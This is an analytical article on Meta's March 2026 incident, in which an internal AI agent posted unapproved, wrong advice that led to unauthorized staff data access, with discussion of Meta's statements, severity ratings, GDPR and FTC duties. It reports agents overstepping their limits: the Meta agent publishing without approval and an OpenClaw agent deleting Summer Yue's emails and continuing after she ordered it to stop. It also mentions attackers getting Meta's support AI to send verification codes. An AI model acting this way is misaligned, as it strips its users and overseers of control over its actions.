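# Meta's public account of its March 2026 AI agent data exposure, and who is responsible when an agent contributes to an incident

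## What happened and what Meta said

In March 2026, an AI agent at Meta posted incorrect technical advice on an internal forum without anyone's approval. An employee followed the advice, and for about two hours Meta staff could access company and user data they weren't authorized to see. Meta confirmed the incident to reporters and rated it SEV1, the company's second-highest severity level. Its spokespeople said that "no user data was mishandled", that the agent had done nothing except answer a question, and that a human could have given the same bad advice.

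Journalists, security vendors and incident databases have since used the case as an example of what can go wrong when a company gives agents access to its internal systems. The case is more complicated than it looks, because the agent's output, an employee's trust in that output and Meta's own systems all seem to have contributed. People who emphasize different factors reach different conclusions about who was responsible. Few facts are public, and nearly all of them come from two news reports, one based on internal Meta documents and the other on statements by a Meta spokesperson, Tracy Clayton.

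### AI agents and OpenClaw

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. A chatbot without tools only displays an answer, and nothing else changes until the reader acts on it. With an agent, surrounding software scans the model's output for commands, such as sending an email, running a program or publishing a reply, and carries them out. The result goes back to the model, which produces the next command, and this repeats until the task ends or somebody stops it. What an agent can do therefore depends heavily on the tools and permissions people have given it. Some agents also have an approval step, where the agent must wait for a person's consent before it acts.

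OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released, under another name, in November 2025. It runs on the user's own machine, relies on an outside language model such as Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models, and takes instructions through messaging apps such as Signal or Telegram. Early users called it "AI with hands", a phrase that Scientific American's *OpenClaw* quotes from social media. It needs broad permissions over things like email and calendars to be useful, and security researchers have criticized it for this.

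Jyoti Mann, who broke the story for The Information, described Meta's tool as an in-house agent similar to OpenClaw. *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (Clayton, 2026), a Verge report republished by the AI Incident Database, likewise called it "similar in nature to OpenClaw within a secure development environment". A development environment is where engineers write and test software, usually separate from the live service. The comparison suggests that the tool could act as well as chat, but it doesn't show which actions Meta had allowed, though posting to a company forum was evidently one of them.

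The two tools are easy to confuse, partly because of an incident a month earlier. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had asked an actual OpenClaw agent to go through her email inbox and check with her before acting, but it started deleting messages without asking. According to VentureBeat, which could not verify the story independently, Yue sent three increasingly urgent messages telling the agent to stop, but it kept going until she rushed to another device to halt it. She blamed context compaction, in which software shortens earlier text because a model can take in only so much at once. She said this had removed her instruction to ask first. Many outlets told the two stories together in March, but as far as anyone has shown, the incidents have little in common technically. Yue's agent deleted the emails itself and ignored her messages to stop, while the agent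 in the March incident wrote a forum post that somebody else acted on.

### The incident, step by step

The incident began when a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer (the "invoking engineer") asked the in-house agent to analyze it.

The agent produced the analysis and then posted a reply to the original question on the forum, where other employees could read it. The Information, which had seen internal communications and an incident report, wrote that the engineer who invoked the agent had not approved the post. The Verge added that only the engineer who requested the reply should have seen it. Neither outlet explained whether the tool's approval step failed or whether it never had one for forum posts. The Verge said it was unclear whether the engineer had planned to post the answer publicly anyway.

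The advice was wrong. Another employee, the acting engineer, followed it. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* described the result as "a domino effect", which ended with some engineers having access to Meta systems that should have been closed to them. The exposure lasted about two hours. During that time, people without authorization could reach the data, whether or not any of them looked at it.

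The Verge reported only that Meta had resolved the issue. The early coverage omits how the company noticed the problem, who closed the access, and whether the engineer who made the original change had to undo it.

The exact day is uncertain too. On Wednesday 18 March, The Information reported that the incident had happened the previous week, which points to the week beginning 9 March. Some later accounts, including the AI Incident Database's otherwise careful *Incident 1471*, date the incident itself to 18 March, the day the news broke.

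### How the story came out

The Information published the story first, and Meta confirmed the incident to that outlet on 18 March, according to VentureBeat. The Verge had published its own report by the afternoon of 19 March, when readers were arguing about it under Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026). The Guardian followed on 20 March, according to the source list in *AI incident at Meta drives improvements in the security and control*, a summary by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE.

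The order matters because Meta did not disclose the incident on its own initiative, as far as the published record goes. A reporter obtained internal documents, and the company's statements came in response to her story and the ones after it. Those statements are Meta's public account. They are distinct from the internal incident report, which Meta wrote for its own use and has not released. (Meta's agents were in the news again in August 2026, when Osmonbekov, in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, reported on a separate episode.)

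### Meta's claims

Meta's statements to the press amount to seven claims.

1. **The incident took place.** A Meta spokesperson confirmed it to The Information.
2. **"No user data was mishandled."** The Information and The Verge both carried this sentence, The Verge with Clayton's name attached. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Meta told the Guardian the same thing in the same words.
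3. **The agent was an internal tool in a protected setting.** This is Clayton's comparison with OpenClaw "within a secure development environment", in The Verge.
4. **The agent only answered a question.** According to Clayton's statement in The Verge, the agent "took no action" beyond replying to a question.
5. **The employee knew it was a machine.** In Clayton's words to The Verge, the employee was "fully aware that they were communicating with an automated bot". As evidence Clayton cited a disclaimer in the footer and the employee's own reply on the thread.
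6. **The acting engineer could have prevented it.** Clayton said that the incident would not have happened if this engineer had "known better, or did other checks". The Verge carried this as well.
7. **A human could have made the same mistake.** The Verge reported this in paraphrase: the agent had posted inaccurate advice, "something a human could have also done". Digital Watch's *AI agent causes internal data leak at Meta* likewise reported Meta's emphasis on human error as a possible cause of similar problems, but did not name the outlet that Meta had told.

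Most of this comes from one person speaking to one outlet. Claims 4, 5 and 6 come from a single short statement that NDTV and Futurism reprinted, so the reprints aren't independent evidence. Claim 7 has the weakest textual support. The Verge's sentence begins with "According to Clayton", but a reader could take the remark about humans as the reporter's interpretation of what Clayton said. Digital Watch's version makes it more likely that Meta did make the point.

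In the fifth claim, "the employee interacting with the system" is ambiguous. It could mean the invoking engineer, who had opened the tool and almost certainly knew what it was, or the acting engineer, who saw the agent's answer in a forum post. Clayton's mention of a reply on the thread suggests the acting engineer, and the claim helps explain why somebody followed bad advice only if it refers to that engineer.

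Other statements attributed to Meta are less well supported. Engadget wrote that "a source" had said there was no evidence that anyone took advantage of the access or made the data public. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* attributed the same assurance to Meta's spokesperson. Both outlets were summarizing The Information, so one of them probably misidentified the speaker. Until someone settles the point, it is safer to treat the assurance as unattributed, because an official statement commits the company in a way that an unnamed source's remark does not. The Decoder also changed "mishandled" to the narrower "misused". A week later, Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, wrote that Meta had said the data did not leak outside the company. That may be true, and it fits what Engadget's source said, but neither The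 Verge nor the outlets that relayed The Information's report in March quoted Meta saying it.

### What the documents add, and what is missing

The incident report and the internal messages support the basic sequence of the forum question, the request for analysis and the unapproved reply. Engadget also relayed from the report that unspecified additional issues had led to the breach. This may be the most important detail in the coverage, because Clayton described only two errors, an inaccurate answer and an engineer not checking it. If Meta's investigators found other causes, the public account leaves out information needed to judge who was responsible. Meta has not said what those causes were. They could be anything from a missing safeguard on the systems involved to a slow alarm.

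The early reports also don't identify the systems that became accessible or give the number of people who could reach them. Nobody has published the original question, the text of the agent's answer or the technical change the engineer made when acting on it. So a reader cannot tell whether the advice was obviously dangerous or something a competent colleague might have suggested. An engineer could cause an exposure like this by loosening an access rule for a test or by copying data to a place with weaker protection, and the published facts fit either. VentureBeat noted in March that nobody had explained the exposure publicly "at a forensic level".

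The scale of the exposure is also unclear. ITPro wrote of "huge amounts" of company data, NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* of "massive amounts", and Landymore, in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, of "troves". None gave a figure. The wording may reflect something in the incident report, but it shows little more than that the data was sensitive and that Meta took the matter seriously.

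### Where the reports differ

Engadget identifies the engineer who acted on the answer as the employee who had posted the question. This is the natural reading, since the person with the problem would be the one to try the answer. But The Verge says only "an employee" and Landymore says "another employee", so it could have been a third person who came across the thread. Engadget's version deserves more weight because it was relaying the outlet that had seen the documents, though a paraphrase of another outlet's reporting is not strong evidence. The detail has some bearing on blame, because someone who asks colleagues for help has reason to expect a serious answer, while someone who finds the thread and applies a stranger's fix to a different problem takes a different sort of risk.

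The Verge reported that the exposure lasted "almost two hours", and The Decoder reported "nearly two hours". ITPro reported "over two hours" and cited The Information, the same report that The Decoder was summarizing. ITPro's figure appears to be a mistake, but the difference is minor.

### Details that the first reports do not support

The most consequential detail added as the story spread is that the agent exposed the data itself. SentiSense's *Meta Experiences Large Sensitive Data Leak Due to AI Agent Error* describes the agent getting past identity and access management, the systems that determine who may see what, and exposing source code and business strategies. In ComplexDiscovery's *When the Agent Goes Off-Script*, the post itself opened access to the data, so that engineers who came across the post could see far more than they should. The article also treats the employee who asked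 the question and the engineer who used the agent as one person. Both versions conflict with The Verge's report, in which a person acted on the agent's advice and the exposure followed. ComplexDiscovery credits its list of exposed material (proprietary code, business strategies and user-related datasets) to The Information and TechCrunch. The other outlets that summarized The Information mention only "sensitive" company and user data, or words to that effect, so the list needs better support.

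Official-looking pages also contain errors. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", wrongly implying that Meta made the program. The OECD labels the text as AI-generated and warns readers not to take it as the organization's official view. INCIBE called the incident an operational failure and sensibly objected to posts that sensationalized it as an AI "rebellion". But its summary describes the engineer consulting the agent directly, which leaves out the colleague between them. INCIBE also states that Meta has since strengthened its controls, but the measures it lists are only "possible actions", and ComplexDiscovery found that Meta had disclosed no specific remediation.

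Much of the expert comment came from people who sell security products. They may be right, but they had no more access to the facts than anyone else. Knowles quoted Gidi Cohen, chief executive of the security firm Bonfy.AI, who attributed the incident with some confidence to a failure to control which data agents can see, and recommended that companies give their agents a Bonfy tool. VentureBeat classed the incident as a "confused deputy" problem, in which a trusted program with high privileges misuses its own authority. It stated as fact that the agent held valid credentials and passed every identity check, and ComplexDiscovery repeated this. That detail does not appear in The Verge's report or in what Engadget and The Decoder relayed from The Information.

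Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, argued nearly the opposite in ITPro. He said the agent "didn't need privileged access to cause a breach" and needed only a human to trust its output. The facts in the first two reports fit his reading better. The agent must have had permission to post on the forum, but nothing in those reports suggests that it had, or used, any authority over the data.

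## The SEV1 rating and the claim that no user data was mishandled

Meta rated the March incident SEV1, its second-highest severity rating, and told reporters that "no user data was mishandled". Both can be accurate, because engineers use severity ratings largely to signal how urgent a problem is, while the statement concerns what happened to the data afterwards. It is less clear how much the statement covers.

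### How Meta rates incidents

SEVs cover more than outages. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, a paper on predicting which code changes will cause trouble, Meta engineers Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) wrote that the company reports a SEV when a product's core functions fail with no workaround, when many customers complain of the same critical problem, or when there is an important problem with privacy, security, pricing or billing. Meta's engineers also use the scale for crashed network switches, although The Decoder and Futurism both described it as a security scale.

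Engineers open SEVs themselves, and Meta encourages them to do so readily. In *The Human Toll of Incidents & Ways To Mitigate It*, a talk that InfoQ published in June 2026, Lexmond said that his team at Meta presents it as "safer to open an incident to get more eyes on it". If nothing is wrong, the team marks the incident as a false positive and writes down what it had suspected. Meta engineers speaking at @Scale, the company's engineering conference, also described encouraging a "culture of SEVs" from an engineer's first day.

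A former Instagram engineer who ran more than 50 SEVs explained what happens next in hamy.xyz's *How Meta runs blameless Post-mortems at scale* (2024). Someone creates a record in Meta's SEV tool, which sends out notifications and keeps the timeline, the discussion and the final report in one place. The incidents with the greatest impact then go to regular review meetings. One meeting takes the worst cases from the whole company, and smaller ones cover particular areas, including privacy. The people there go through the incident in order, from its start and detection to the point where the right team heard about it, the point where engineers stopped the damage and the point where they had fixed the problem for everyone affected. The person in charge of the SEV closes it only when the follow-up work is finished. (The stated purpose of these reviews is to learn, without assigning blame, as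 Maurer, in *Fail at Scale*, explained in 2015.)

*A Large Scale Study of Data Center Network Reliability* (Meza et al., 2018) describes how incident reports were written when Meta was still called Facebook. The engineers who responded to an incident, or whose service it affected, wrote the report, and a review checked that it was accurate and complete. If Meta still follows this practice, people close to the March incident wrote the report that The Information saw. According to hamy.xyz, a review begins with what happened, the root cause and the impact on customers or the business. So Meta probably has its own written answer to whether anybody opened the data, but that part of the report hasn't come out.

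Meta has not published the SEV1 criteria it applied in March. The clearest public account of the levels, by Meza and colleagues, is old and concerns infrastructure. It describes three levels, from SEV3, with no external outage, to SEV1, a widespread external outage. Their SEV1 example was a load-balancing error in January 2012 that brought down a data center's network and took engineers about four hours to resolve. Their SEV2 example was a faulty hardware module that caused 2.4% of requests to fail during a five-minute disruption.

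SEV1 was the top level on the 2018 scale. By March 2026 it was second from the top, so Meta has either added a level or renumbered them. The criteria must also have been different, or at least broader, because an exposure confined to employees causes no external outage and would have been a SEV3 under the 2018 definitions. The March rating therefore seems to depend on rules for privacy or security incidents that outsiders have never seen. Such rules may have existed in 2018 too, since that study dealt only with networks.

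### What the rating can tell us

Engineers who discover that the wrong people can access sensitive data rarely know at first whether anyone has looked at it. Finding out may take days, and they need to cut off access sooner, so they have to rate the incident by what might have happened. *Severity Levels*, a public guide from the incident-response software company PagerDuty, tells responders who are unsure between two levels to choose the higher one and debate the rating in the review afterward.

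People do this in practice. Adaptive Capacity Labs' *What does the term severity mean*, based on the consultancy's work with engineering teams, reported that engineers sometimes declare a level they can't yet justify because they would rather rate an incident too high than too low. Some teams also use the level to decide who gets called or which follow-up work comes first, and managers may welcome a high level because it helps them ask for more staff. The consultancy concluded that severity levels are "negotiable constructs" and don't objectively measure anything.

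*Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019), which contains an expanded version of the 2018 network study, reports that Facebook rated an incident by its worst point and did not lower the rating as engineers brought the problem under control. If Meta still follows that rule, an exposure that looked dangerous for two hours would remain a SEV1 even after investigators concluded that nobody had used it.

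All this explains how a SEV1 could turn out to have done no harm to users, but it doesn't make the rating meaningless. Meta's engineers open SEVs readily, but that doesn't mean they readily rate them SEV1. According to Lexmond, they also have a SEV4 for low-stakes problems that mainly need coordination. Somebody rated the March incident near the most serious end of the scale, and none of the reports mentions Meta later lowering the rating. The rating is good evidence that people inside the company thought the potential harm was serious, but it is very little help in determining whether anyone opened the data.

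### What Meta denied

Meta's denial covered only user data. The Information reported that the exposure also included company data, so the denial could be true even if an engineer had copied confidential business records. There is no sign that anyone did, but most of the later coverage did not mention that the denial left this possibility open.

"Mishandled" is vaguer still, because it has no fixed meaning in data protection. Four different things can happen to data when access controls fail:

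- People without authorization become able to reach it.
- One of them opens it, perhaps by running a search that returns more than expected.
- Somebody copies it or uses it for something.
- It leaves the company, for example in an email or on a personal device.

Meta can hardly have been denying that the data was accessible, since it had confirmed as much. But one could reasonably say that a company mishandles its users' data when it lets the wrong employees access it, because users can only rely on Meta to control which of its staff see their data. In that sense, the statement that no user data was mishandled is false.

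A more generous reading is that no employee did anything improper with the data once it was accessible. The spokesperson probably meant this, and Futurism seems to have understood the statement this way when it wrote that nothing "nefarious" appeared to have happened. On this reading, Meta denied that anyone copied user data, used it or took it out of the company, but it is unclear whether Meta also denied that anyone opened it. A spokesperson could sincerely say that nobody had mishandled anything even if an engineer had run a query, seen some strangers' records and closed the window.

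The second assurance was that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access or made the data public. Engadget attributed this to a source, and The Decoder attributed it to Meta's spokesperson. It is narrower and more careful than the first assurance. Engadget remarked that the outcome might be due more to "dumb luck" than to anything else. The third assurance, from Knowles, was that the data did not leak outside the company.

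| What may have happened to the data | "No user data was mishandled" | No evidence of exploitation or publication | No leak outside Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized staff could reach it | Not denied, on the generous reading | Not denied | Not denied |
| Someone opened it | Unclear | Unclear, since looking is not necessarily exploiting | Not denied |
| Someone copied or used it | Denied for user data | No evidence of it | Not denied |
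| It left the company | Denied for user data | No evidence that it became public | Denied |

Even if all three assurances are accurate, then, some employees may have seen user data that they had no right to see.

### How strong "no evidence" is

A company can find no evidence of abuse because no abuse occurred, or because its systems don't record enough to show it. The main way to tell which is true is to check access logs, which record who read which data and when. Meta didn't mention access logs in any of the statements that reporters quoted.

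To rule out improper access, investigators would first need to identify who had gained access by mistake. This would mean reconstructing the permissions from before the engineer's change and comparing them with those during the exposure. Some Meta engineers have good reasons to read user data in their work, and their queries would look much like those of someone who should not have had access.

The logs would also have to include reads, which many systems record less thoroughly than changes. Investigators would need to trace each read to a person, which is difficult if the request went through an account that several people or programs share. A search tool or another AI agent running with an engineer's permissions might also have collected newly available data without anyone choosing to look at it. To distinguish viewing from copying, investigators would want to know how much data each request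 returned and where it went, such as to a screen or a file.

In the network incidents that Meza and colleagues studied, engineers measured an incident's duration from when its root cause took effect until they had fixed that cause. If Meta measured the March exposure the same way, the two hours cover the whole period in which access was open, but if the count began at the first alarm, access was open for longer. Either way, a file saved during the exposure would stay readable after engineers restored the permissions.

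Finding no trace of improper access is stronger evidence that none occurred when the logs are more likely to record it. Suppose that, if someone had looked at the data improperly, investigators would have found a trace with probability *d*, and that they never raise a false alarm. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds that nobody looked improperly by 1/(1 − *d*). That factor is 20 if the logs catch 95% of improper reads, but only about 1.1 if they catch 10%, in which case the search provides almost no evidence. No public information indicates where in this range Meta's systems fall.

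Allegations in an earlier lawsuit bear on this. In September 2025 Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, which Meta owns, sued Meta in federal court in San Francisco. He alleged that about 1,500 WhatsApp engineers had unrestricted access to user data and could move or steal it without detection or an audit trail, and that Meta had retaliated against him for raising such problems. WhatsApp's spokesperson replied that Meta had dismissed Baig for poor performance and that his claims distorted the team's work. No court had ruled on the allegations at the time. If they are true, and if the systems in the March incident had the same weakness, finding "no evidence" of mishandling would do very little to show that none occurred. But nobody has said that the March incident involved WhatsApp's systems.

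Meta could settle much of this by publishing the relevant part of its incident report. Gergely Orosz, who writes the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, noted in June 2026 that Meta had published a postmortem and an apology after the 2021 outage that took down all its services, but had not done so for a security breach on 30 May 2026. In that breach, attackers took over Instagram accounts by getting Meta's support AI to send verification codes to email addresses they controlled. Meta investigated it through the SEV process too. So Meta's silence about the details in March was not unusual and isn't a sign that the logs contained something bad.

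### The European definition of a breach

Article 4(12) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines a personal data breach as a "breach of security" that leads to results such as the destruction or loss of data, or "unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, personal data". The GDPR doesn't use the word "mishandled". The result can be accidental, nobody needs to have misused the data, and there is no exception for a company's own employees.

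The definition requires a failure of security. *Personal Data Breach (Article 4(12) GDPR)*, a legal commentary, points out that a company that processes data without a legal basis infringes the GDPR but does not necessarily cause a breach in this sense. The March incident meets this requirement because a change to Meta's systems let people past limits meant to keep them out. It is unclear whether any data was disclosed or accessed, and whether the data belonged to people the GDPR protects. Meta has hundreds of millions of users in Europe, but no report says whose data was involved.

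If nobody opened the data, lawyers could disagree about whether a breach occurred. "Access" most naturally means that someone got in. "Disclosure" is wider, and Article 4(2) of the GDPR treats making data available as one form of it. *Article 33 notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, a guide to the notification rules, gives the example of software so poorly secured that outsiders can get at personal data. A company in Meta's position could answer that its engineers are not outsiders and that data no one opened has not been disclosed. Both arguments are reasonable, and the definition doesn't settle which is right.

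However, companies bear the burden of proving that an incident was not a personal data breach, according to *What kind of data breaches are relevant under the GDPR*, a page by the international law firm Freshfields. A spokesperson can tell a reporter that there is no evidence of abuse without explaining further, but a regulator could ask how the company knows.

Article 33 requires a company to notify the data protection authority of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. Even when no notification is due, Article 33(5) requires the company to record the facts, the effects and what it did about them, so that the authority can check its decision. If the March incident was a breach under the GDPR, Meta should therefore have a written account of it besides the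 one in its SEV tool.

The 72-hour deadline would have passed at about the time the news came out. If the incident happened in the week beginning 9 March and Meta recognized it as a breach the same day, the deadline would have been 18 March at the latest, and possibly several days earlier. Whether Meta notified anyone is not public.

The EU is considering looser rules. The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would give companies 96 hours to notify the authority of a breach, and would require them to do so only when the breach is likely to result in a high risk (LexBlog, 2025). The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes the aim as concentrating on higher-risk incidents. Member states were still discussing a compromise at the end of May 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Presidency revised compromise text on the Digital Omnibus*,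 2026). The 72-hour rule was still in force on 20 August (Bright Defense, *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, 2026), so the stricter rules applied in March.

### The FTC's order on employee access

The second standard is a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order that applies specifically to Meta. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, agreed to pay $5 billion to settle FTC allegations that it had violated an earlier privacy order. The new order took effect in 2020 and binds the company for twenty years.

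Part VII of the order requires a privacy program with several safeguards. One covers Facebook's data warehouses, the large stores where it gathers data for analysis. For any warehouse table known to contain users' information, the company must design, implement and maintain controls that limit access to employees who have a business need for it.

The order's safeguard concerns who can access the data, which is closer to what went wrong in March than anything in Meta's statement. Even if nobody with access misused the data, that would not satisfy the safeguard. If the exposed systems included warehouse tables with user information, the controls failed to meet the order's requirements for about two hours.

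That would not automatically put Meta in violation. The order requires the company to run a system of controls, and a reasonable system can fail once. To judge whether this one was reasonable, the FTC would want to know how a single engineer's change could expose so much data, whether anyone else had to approve it, and how quickly the company noticed. None of these facts are public. The exposed data may not have been in a warehouse, in which case the FTC would have to rely on the order's more general requirement to protect user information against internal risks.

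Meta also would not have had to report the incident under the order's special notification rule. That rule applies when outside parties, such as app developers, obtain or use the information of 500 or more users in violation of Facebook's platform terms. It does not cover an exposure limited to employees.

### Three possible versions of the incident

Nobody has published what the logs contain, so the three hypothetical versions below show how the law would apply to different possible contents. In each version, the exposed data included personal information about European users, and some of the data was in a data warehouse.

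If nobody opened the data, Meta's statement is true in all but the strictest sense, in which exposing the data already counts as mishandling it. Whether there was a breach under the GDPR depends on whether making data available to colleagues amounts to disclosing it. If it does, Meta would still have a good argument for not notifying the authority, because data that no one saw is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Meta would need logs good enough to support that argument, and it would have to keep a record of the breach. The FTC's question about access controls doesn't depend on whether anyone opened the data.

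If one engineer opened a table by accident, realized what it was and closed it, this would still be a breach under Article 4(12), because the engineer accessed personal data without authorization. The duty to notify would depend on the risk. According to European regulators' guidelines, harm may be less likely when the company can trust the recipient, although the breach has still occurred. If an employee bound by confidentiality glanced at a list of device types, the company probably wouldn't need to report it. The risk would be harder to dismiss if the table held private messages or health information, especially if the engineer knew one of the people concerned. Yet in all of these situations a spokesperson might feel entitled to say that no user data was mishandled.

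If an engineer deliberately copied records, Meta's statement would be false on any ordinary understanding. Any copying would plainly be a breach, and Meta would have to notify the authority unless it could show that a risk to people was unlikely, which is difficult once a copy exists outside the controls meant to protect it. If the risk was high, Article 34 would generally require Meta to tell those people too. Accidental copying is less clear-cut. An engineer might save the results of a test query without noticing that they included user records, and delete them when told. Meta could perhaps still have called that harmless, but it would have needed to know about the copy first. For the FTC, copying would be evidence of what can happen when the controls fail, and would make it harder to describe the failure as a technicality.

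Under the proposed European reform, an accidental glance at the data would almost never be reported to a regulator, because it would seldom create a high risk. Copying might still be reported, depending on what the engineer copied and why.

The March reports by Engadget, The Decoder and Knowles mention no regulatory inquiry. All appeared within about two weeks of the incident, and companies' breach notifications to European authorities are normally confidential, so an inquiry could have begun without the reporters knowing. In the EU, the matter would fall first to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta because its European headquarters are in Dublin. Britain has its own regulator and its own version of the EU's data protection law, the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016).

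## Whether the agent only answered a question

Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". As far as anyone knows, this is true of the systems that held the data, because a person made the change that exposed it. But the agent posted its answer on a forum without approval, and Meta's own security advice puts sending messages in the same category as changing a system.

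Meta never denied that the agent posted its answer. Clayton's phrase "aside from" makes an exception for "providing a response," and The Verge, paraphrasing Clayton, wrote more explicitly that the agent took no "technical action" beyond posting inaccurate advice. But "providing a response" could mean either showing the answer to the engineer, who had asked only for an analysis, or publishing it where other employees could use it.

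### How an agent posts a message

Meta has not published its tool's design, so this is a general description of how such agents work.

A person types an instruction, for example to look at a forum question and work out the problem. Software combines this with the developer's standing instructions and a list of available tools, and passes everything to the model. The model's output may be ordinary prose, or it may include a structured request to use a tool. A request to post on a forum would give the name of the posting tool, the thread and the text of the reply. The software then passes the request to the forum.

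The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025), part of the specification for a widely used way of connecting models to tools, describes tools as "model-controlled". This means the model can select a tool based on the user's request and the surrounding context, without the user naming it.

Before the post goes through, the forum's software checks whether the account behind the request may post there. Whether the agent uses its own account or the user's, the check shows only that the account may post, not that anyone wanted this particular post. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that finds a software subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount are both within the agent's limits, but nobody gave it the job of signing contracts. Meta's agent was in a similar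 position if it had permission to post but had been asked only for an analysis.

With an approval step, the software would hold the model's request to post to the forum, show the engineer the draft, and post it only if the engineer agreed. The Model Context Protocol says there "SHOULD" always be a person who can refuse the use of a tool, and recommends showing users what a tool is about to receive. This is advice, and developers choose the form of the interaction. The July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) keeps the same advice.

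Telling an agent to ask before acting is weaker protection than an approval step in the surrounding software, which works whatever the model writes. The instruction is just more text for the model, which will usually follow it but may not.

Some agents can also post without making a separate request. *Groups*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, explains that the agent's final answer now posts automatically to a group chat by default. In May 2026 the same page gave the opposite default, under which the answer stayed private unless the model used a messaging tool. One line in a settings file could therefore determine whether the same output stayed private or reached everyone in the chat. Clayton compared Meta's tool to OpenClaw, but nobody has said whether Meta's tool had a setting like this.

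### Was posting an action?

Clayton was probably drawing a valid distinction between this agent and one that runs commands on live systems. None of the first reports suggests that the agent touched the systems that became accessible. If the acting engineer had ignored the post, the data would have stayed closed. OpenAI's guide uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential thing an agent can bring about before somebody else has to make a decision. On the published facts, the agent in March did no more than post a wrong answer on a forum, and the exposure required a further decision by a person. Meta could fairly object to headlines such as Intelligibberish's *Meta's Rogue AI Agent Granted Engineers Access to Systems They Shouldn't See* (2026).

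However, publishing the answer also changed who could be harmed by it. While it was only on the invoking engineer's screen, it could do damage only if that engineer used it or passed it on. Once it was on the forum, it reached someone who could change a system and who, according to most reports, had a problem to solve. The invoking engineer had no chance to check the answer before it was posted. The Verge similarly noted that a human might have tested the advice further before sharing it.

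Meta's own guidance makes it hard to treat a message as something less than an action. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published about four months before the incident, sets out three properties that are risky in combination:

- The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can "change state or communicate externally".

An agent that needs all three in one session should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. The article's main example is an email assistant, and one of the safe designs lets it write to new people only after a human has checked the draft.

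The rule doesn't show that Meta broke its own policy in March. It is meant to limit prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, and Meta warns that it does not sufficiently protect against an agent's ordinary mistakes. The word "externally" may also not cover an internal forum. The article describes a hypothetical internal coding agent whose developers want as little human intervention as possible so that it can work at scale. If the March tool had no approval step for forum posts, somebody may have left it out deliberately.

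Meta's newer consumer agent, Muse, asks for approval more explicitly. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), from September, lists sending an email, like making a purchase, as a "sensitive action" that requires a check with the user. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), a system separate from the agent, called Sentinel, decides whether to allow an action that Muse suggests, block it or refer it to the user. Muse's design doesn't show how the March tool worked, and an email to a stranger carries different risks from a reply to a colleague. Still, Meta now tells its customers that sending a message is the kind of action an agent should ask about.

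An approval step might not have prevented the exposure, because the engineer who invoked the agent could have read the draft, found it plausible and approved it. Meta executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start doing so reflexively, which is why Muse lets some lower-risk tasks proceed without asking again. Sentinel has not ended the concerns inside Meta either. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reported in November that Muse's unrequested actions had led employees to worry that it might be mixing up conversations between accounts and exposing private data.

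Clayton's sentence is defensible as a claim about the exposed systems, but it omits the most important fact about what the agent did, which is that nobody had approved the post. It would have been more accurate to say that the agent published an unapproved answer and changed nothing else.

### Whose credentials?

Some outside analysts have described a more serious failure, in which the agent misused its access rights. Intelligibberish turned VentureBeat's unsupported statement about valid credentials into a claim that the agent had the credentials of the engineer who invoked it. The agent may have worked through this engineer's account, since many agents use their user's permissions. But that isn't in the first reports, so the claim is best read as outsiders' analysis.

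VentureBeat is right that an identity check can't stop an agent with permission to post from posting something nobody wants. Its "confused deputy" comparison probably fits the engineer who acted on bad advice better than it fits the agent, because the authority that mattered was that engineer's ability to change Meta's systems.

### Did the agent go rogue?

Jyoti Mann's report for The Information called the agent "rogue" in its headline and opening sentence, and most outlets adopted the word. Clayton's quoted statements don't use it. "Rogue" usually suggests that an agent defied an order, which is closer to what happened to Summer Yue.

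Yue, the Meta alignment director whose OpenClaw agent deleted her emails in February 2026, said in a post that she had asked it for suggestions about what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the post on his blog. Her screenshot shows the agent running commands to find and trash emails while she objected. One command, which the agent labeled a "nuclear option", would trash everything in the inbox older than 15 February except messages on a list to keep.

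Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that the routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, and that Yue called trusting it with her real one a "rookie mistake". She had also deleted every line she could find in the agent's instruction files that told it to be proactive, though she wondered whether she had missed something. When she confronted the agent, it acknowledged breaking her instruction and reported that it had saved a rule to get explicit approval in future. Software that blocked deletions without her consent would have been a firmer safeguard, because a saved rule is still only an instruction to the model.

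If Yue is right about context compaction, the model no longer had her original instruction when it began deleting, so even this case is not simple disobedience. The fact that it continued after she told it to stop is better evidence that it ignored her, unless the software was slow to pass on her messages.

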